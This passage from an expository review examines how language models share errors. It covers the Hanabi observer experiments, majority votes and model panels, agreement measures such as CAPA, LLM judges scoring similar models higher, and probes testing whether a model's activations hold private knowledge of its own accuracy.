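Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) found the same pattern among copies of one model in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*. They used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give one another hints. Each player secretly followed one of two conventions for interpreting hints, and language models had to infer which one from a transcript of the opening rounds. Three samples from one model acted as three observers of the same player.

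On players about whom the transcript contained evidence, a single GPT-5.4-mini sample was wrong 32% of the time and a single Claude Opus 5.5 sample 11% of the time. All three observers were wrong together 16% of the time for the weaker model and 9% for the stronger one. With independent errors, those figures would have been 3.4% and 0.15%. Beaumaster and Schrater convert this into an effective number of independent observers,

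*n* = ln(probability that all are wrong) / ln(probability that one is wrong).

The three copies of GPT-5.4-mini were equivalent to 1.64 independent observers, and the three copies of Opus 5.5 were equivalent to 1.11. When Opus reasoned for 13 times as long, it was no more accurate on these players, and the figure stayed at about 1.1.

Sampling more answers therefore helps little on questions that a model tends to get wrong. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested this kind of polling on five benchmarks where answers are hard to verify. Even with 25 times the compute of a single answer, polling did not consistently improve accuracy. A later version of the paper, *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, extends the conclusion to polls of many models, which often made the same mistakes.

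### Changing how the question is asked

In the Hanabi experiment, the models made an error that rewording the prompt can expose. When the transcript contained no evidence about a player, they mostly answered "A", the name of the convention that the prompt listed first. Opus 5.5 did this 89% of the time, so two of its answers would agree at least 80% of the time, although they were right only about half the time.

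Beaumaster and Schrater then swapped the definitions of the two conventions but kept their names. The models still mostly answered "A", which now meant the opposite convention. Comparing answers to the two prompts would expose this preference for "A". But for players the models had evidence about, three copies given the swapped definitions were still worth only 1.08 to 1.51 independent observers. The errors on these players came mostly from how the models read the evidence, which the swap didn't change.

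Translating a question changes its wording more than paraphrasing does. It might also expose a false belief that the model expresses in only one language, perhaps because its training texts in that language repeat a local myth.

The earlier comparisons of accuracy on text and images don't by themselves show how reliable a shared answer is. Suppose a model is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions in text and 75% of the same questions as images. These accuracies are compatible with very different patterns of error:

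| How the errors overlap | Answers agree | Shared answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| As much as possible | 95% | 79% |
| Independently | 65% | 92% |
| Not at all | 55% | 100% |

The pairs of formats that agree most often are also the least accurate when they agree. Consistency between formats can't show on its own whether the answers are correct, since two formats could agree 95% of the time even if nearly all their answers were wrong. To assess how well cross-modal agreement indicates correctness, researchers need to report both how often the answers match and how often the matching answers are correct.

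Compatible answers don't always come from one stable belief, either. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked models to secretly choose a number from a list of ten and answer yes-or-no questions about it. After each question, they asked in a separate copy of the conversation which number the model had chosen. The number GPT-4o named changed after 43% of questions, though its answers in the main conversation never contradicted one another. The model had nowhere to record a choice, so it may never have made one and may just have given answers that fit its earlier ones.

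### Three measures of shared error

Two models answering multiple-choice questions may fail on the same questions, and they may also choose the same wrong option. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly, are both wrong on 10% of all questions, and choose the same wrong option on 6% of all questions.

Error correlation measures the overlap in which questions the models fail. If both have the error rate *e*, the correlation is

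ρ = [Pr(both wrong) − *e*²] / [*e*(1 − *e*)].

Here it is (0.10 − 0.04) / 0.16, or about 0.38. Independent errors would give 0.

Agreement when both err measures how often the wrong answers match. In the example it is 6% divided by 10%, or 60%, whereas models choosing at random among the three wrong options would match 33% of the time. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong answers always match, so this measure is 100% and only the overlap in which questions the models get wrong matters.

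Chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), from Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, combines the two kinds of overlap. It compares the observed agreement with what two independent models of the same accuracy would show:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

Observed agreement is the chance that the models would choose the same option if each picked according to its own probabilities. Expected agreement, for questions with *m* options, is

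*p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) / (*m* − 1),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option. If the models in the example put all their probability on one option, they agree on 76% of questions: 70% where both are right and 6% where they share a wrong answer. Expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or 65.3%, so κ is about 0.31. A value of 0 means that the models agree as often as independent ones would, and 1 means that they always agree.

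Observed agreement can be computed without labels, but expected agreement requires them because it depends on how much probability each model gives to the correct answer. The other two measures also require labels.

### More accurate models share more errors

Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models on two collections of difficult multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same group. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy. It was only slightly greater on harder questions, so the researchers don't think difficulty explains most of the trend.

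In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models agree when both are wrong. They used two public leaderboards, Stanford University's HELM and one run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models.

| | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Average agreement when both err | 60% | 42% |
| Agreement expected from random wrong answers | 33% | 13% |
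| Increase if both models come from the same developer | 2 points | 7 points |
| Increase if both have the same architecture | — | 8 points |
| Increase if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 14 points | 5 points |

The last three rows come from a statistical model that includes these characteristics together. On HELM, higher accuracy was associated with a much larger increase in shared errors than having the same developer was, so choosing models from different companies wouldn't remove most of the overlap. Some pairs with no known connection made almost identical errors. For example, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

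Mistakes in the answer key could produce part of the trend, because two models that both answer a miskeyed question correctly appear to share an error. Suppose a test of 1,000 questions has 20 miskeyed questions, which every model answers correctly. Two weak models are both wrong on another 200 questions and give the same wrong answer on 80 of them, so their measured agreement is 100/220, or 45%. Two strong models are both wrong on only 20 other questions and give the same wrong answer on 8, so their measured agreement is 28/40, or 70%. In both pairs, the genuine errors match 40% of the time. The strong models look more alike because miskeyed questions make up half of their apparent errors.

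Shared errors also affect how one model grades another. When Kim and colleagues used a leading model's answers as the answer key, less accurate models looked better than they were, because the judge accepted wrong answers that matched its own, and more accurate models looked worse. Goel and colleagues asked judge models to mark written answers without a key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model was about 10 points more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions. Across nine judges, models more similar to the judge still received higher scores after the researchers adjusted for accuracy.

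### Shared difficulty

Models may fail together just because some questions are hard. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and two models each get 95% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones right. Their errors are independent within each half. Each model is wrong on 30% of questions overall, so the usual baseline, which multiplies the two error rates, predicts that both will be wrong on 9%. Both are wrong on about 15%.

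Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalyzed the two leaderboards with a baseline that includes difficulty. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing, in which the probability that model *j* gets item *i* right is

Φ(*a*ᵢθ*ⱼ* + *d*ᵢ).

Here θ*ⱼ* is the model's ability, *d*ᵢ reflects how easy the item is, *a*ᵢ measures how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ converts the sum to a probability using the normal distribution. Once the baseline included difficulty, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

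Jo and colleagues found that the estimated correlation between models' errors depended on which models they included. When they analyzed only OpenAI's models, the errors looked uncorrelated, because the method treated questions that all of those models got wrong as difficult. Adding models from other developers showed that some of those questions weren't hard for all models, and the estimated correlation between OpenAI's models rose. Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain any pattern of shared errors as independent. They conclude that the amount of excess agreement depends partly on the analyst's choices.

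Difficulty in this sense includes shared misconceptions, because the researchers treated each answer option as a separate item and a wrong option that attracts nearly every model counts as difficult. Their analysis addresses whether models are more alike than the questions would make them. It doesn't make the models independent given the correct answer alone, as an estimate from agreement rates requires.

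Beaumaster and Schrater separated the effect of shared difficulty from that of model-specific errors in the Hanabi data. Across all players, three copies of Opus 5.5 were wrong together 18.6 times as often as independence predicts. An item-response model with difficulty and accuracy predicted a ratio of 11.2, so model-specific errors raised the rate by a further factor of about 1.7. GPT-5.4-mini showed no such excess. On players with evidence, a team of different Claude models failed together less often than three copies of Opus (7.5% against 9.0%), although its members were less accurate on average. Mixing models removed the errors specific to one model but left the shared difficulty.

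### Votes and forecasts from several models

The value of a vote across models depends on whether their wrong answers differ from one another. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had Qwen3-235B write 12 solutions to each problem, then compared choosing its most common answer with following a panel of four models from different developers. Each panel member solved the problem once without seeing the other solutions. The last column shows how often all four gave the same wrong answer.

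| Test | Vote of 12 samples | Panel of four models | Unanimous and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (30 competition problems) | 36.7% | 56.7% | 0% |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 65.4% | 72.6% | 4.0% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 33.3% | 35.9% | 3.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 43.8% | 46.2% | 14.3% |

The panel did better on every test, and Liu reports that less correlated errors explain the gain, even when the models compared are equally accurate. The advantage was largest in competition mathematics, where a problem has many possible wrong answers and models that err rarely give the same one. This helps explain why the panel did better even though polling fails on factual questions, where a popular misconception can lead many models to the same wrong answer.

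The 14.3% on MMLU-Pro is harder to explain. Liu suggests that a fixed list of ten options forces wrong answers to coincide, but four models choosing at random among nine wrong options would all pick the same one only once in 729 times. The panel's accuracy of about 46% is also surprisingly low, since Goel and colleagues measured 51% for the much older Llama 3.1 70B on a large part of the same test. Some of the unanimous "errors" may therefore come from how Liu posed or graded the questions.

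Results on Colombian law are less favorable to voting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote doesn't show which one.

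The 15 models in Manrique and colleagues' study were right on 75% of questions on average, and a majority vote beat 11 of them. The vote didn't beat the best model, and only by that comparison is the paper right to conclude that voting doesn't help. Someone without labels wouldn't know which model was best, so the vote could still be a sensible choice. Shared errors removed most of the potential gain, since a vote among 15 models with the same accuracies but independent errors would have been right on about 98% of questions.

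The 87% also needs a baseline. If it is the average share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, it is always 100% on any question that only one model fails. Two failing models that guessed would average 67%. Some shared failures came from flaws in the questions. Two of the ten hardest asked about a resolution that the models hadn't received, and one had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

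In forecasting, a measure can exaggerate how much models' errors overlap. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimate probabilities for 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, and Spiro describes the three as a single oracle with noise.

Here an error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The outcome is the same for every forecaster, so their errors correlate even when their forecasts are unrelated. Suppose two forecasters choose probabilities at random, with a standard deviation of 0.2, for events that happen half the time. The outcome adds a shared variance of 0.25 to both errors, and each forecast adds a separate variance of 0.04. The correlation between their errors is 0.25/0.29, or 0.86, which is higher than Spiro's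 figure for the models.

The correlation of 0.77 therefore isn't good evidence that the models share beliefs. A fairer test would correlate the forecasts separately among events that happened and events that didn't, which would also test for conditional independence. Better evidence from the same study is that all three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, a bias that a consensus forecast would keep.

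### How shared errors inflate estimated accuracy

The effect of correlation on an estimate from agreement rates follows from the definition of ρ. Suppose several views answer yes-or-no questions, each with the error rate *e*, and every pair has the error correlation ρ. Two views disagree when exactly one is wrong, so they agree on a share

*a* = 1 − 2(1 − ρ)*e*(1 − *e*)

of questions. The estimator that assumes independence sets ρ to 0 and looks for the error rate *ê* that would produce the same agreement. Therefore

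*ê*(1 − *ê*) = (1 − ρ)*e*(1 − *e*).

If each view is wrong on 20% of questions, *e*(1 − *e*) is 0.16. With a correlation of 0.4, the right side is 0.096, and solving for *ê* gives 10.8%. The estimated accuracy is 89.2%, although the true accuracy is 80%. The table repeats the calculation for other correlations.

| Error correlation | Two views agree | Estimated accuracy of each view | True accuracy of each view | Shared answers that are right |
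|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.0% | 80.0% | 80% | 94.1% |
| 0.2 | 74.4% | 84.9% | 80% | 90.3% |
| 0.4 | 80.8% | 89.2% | 80% | 87.1% |
| 0.6 | 87.2% | 93.1% | 80% | 84.4% |
| 0.8 | 93.6% | 96.7% | 80% | 82.1% |

As the correlation rises, the views agree more often and their shared answers become less reliable. The average correlations between LLM judges reported earlier, 0.21 and 0.39, are close to those in the second and third rows.

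Adding a third view doesn't solve the problem of correlated errors. Liu models these errors by letting the difficulty of questions vary according to a beta distribution. If each view has an error rate of 20% and the correlation between errors is 0.4, a second view is wrong 52% of the time when the first is wrong, and a third is wrong 66% of the time when both are wrong. All three are therefore wrong on about 6.8% of questions (0.2 × 0.52 × 0.66), compared with 0.8% if their errors were independent. About 90% of their unanimous answers are right, compared with 98.5% with independent errors.

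We could correct the estimate if we knew the correlation. A company might measure it on programs its engineers have labeled and then use the formula on new ones. But the corrected estimate is very sensitive to the correlation. If two equally accurate views agree on 80.8% of the new programs, a correlation of 0.4 implies that each is wrong on 20%, and a correlation of 0.6 implies 40%. The correlation could easily be higher on flaws engineers can't detect, because many models learned from code and comments by people who missed the same kinds of flaw.

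### Does a probe read the model's own knowledge?

Probes on different models may also agree because they respond to something the models have in common. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's activations contain information about its own accuracy that another model's activations don't. They call this information privileged knowledge.

One experiment used probes trained to predict, from a question alone, whether a particular model would answer it correctly. One probe read that model's own activations, while others read a different model's activations on the same question. If a model's activations contain useful information about its own accuracy that other models' activations lack, the probe on its own activations should predict better.

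The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B, with three sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. On the full test sets, a model's own activations did not reliably predict its success better than another model's activations did. On most of the factual sets, Gemma's activations were the best outside predictor of the other models' success. A probe that predicts a model's errors well therefore does not show that it has found the model's knowledge of its own limits, because another model's activations would have provided the same signal.

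The models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems, and this overlap can hide private information. If Gemma's activations predict whether Gemma answers a question correctly, they also predict fairly well whether Llama does. Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

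On these questions, probes on a model's own activations did better in all nine combinations of model and factual data set. They had no advantage in the earliest layers, but a reliable one emerged about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the network, which fits with the model retrieving facts there. On mathematics, they had no consistent advantage at any depth. Whether a model can solve a mathematics problem seems to depend mostly on features of the problem that other models represent too.

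The private signal was weak. In one comparison on TriviaQA, the probe on Gemma's own activations had an AUROC of about 0.53, averaged over layers, compared with 0.50 for the best outside probe. The test may also exaggerate the gap. If an outside probe partly detects whether its own model can answer the question, that signal helps it on the full test set but always favors the wrong prediction on the selected questions. The gap would still be evidence of information specific to each model, but it wouldn't measure how much information a model has about its own accuracy.

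These probes also predict whether a model will be right, not what the right answer is, and the researchers needed correct answers to train them. The company with the suspect program could put one probe on its own model and another on a different developer's model, and each probe might predict that its model's verdict was correct. If both probes had learned that verdicts on short, familiar-looking code are usually right, they would also agree about a short program whose flaw looks like ordinary code.
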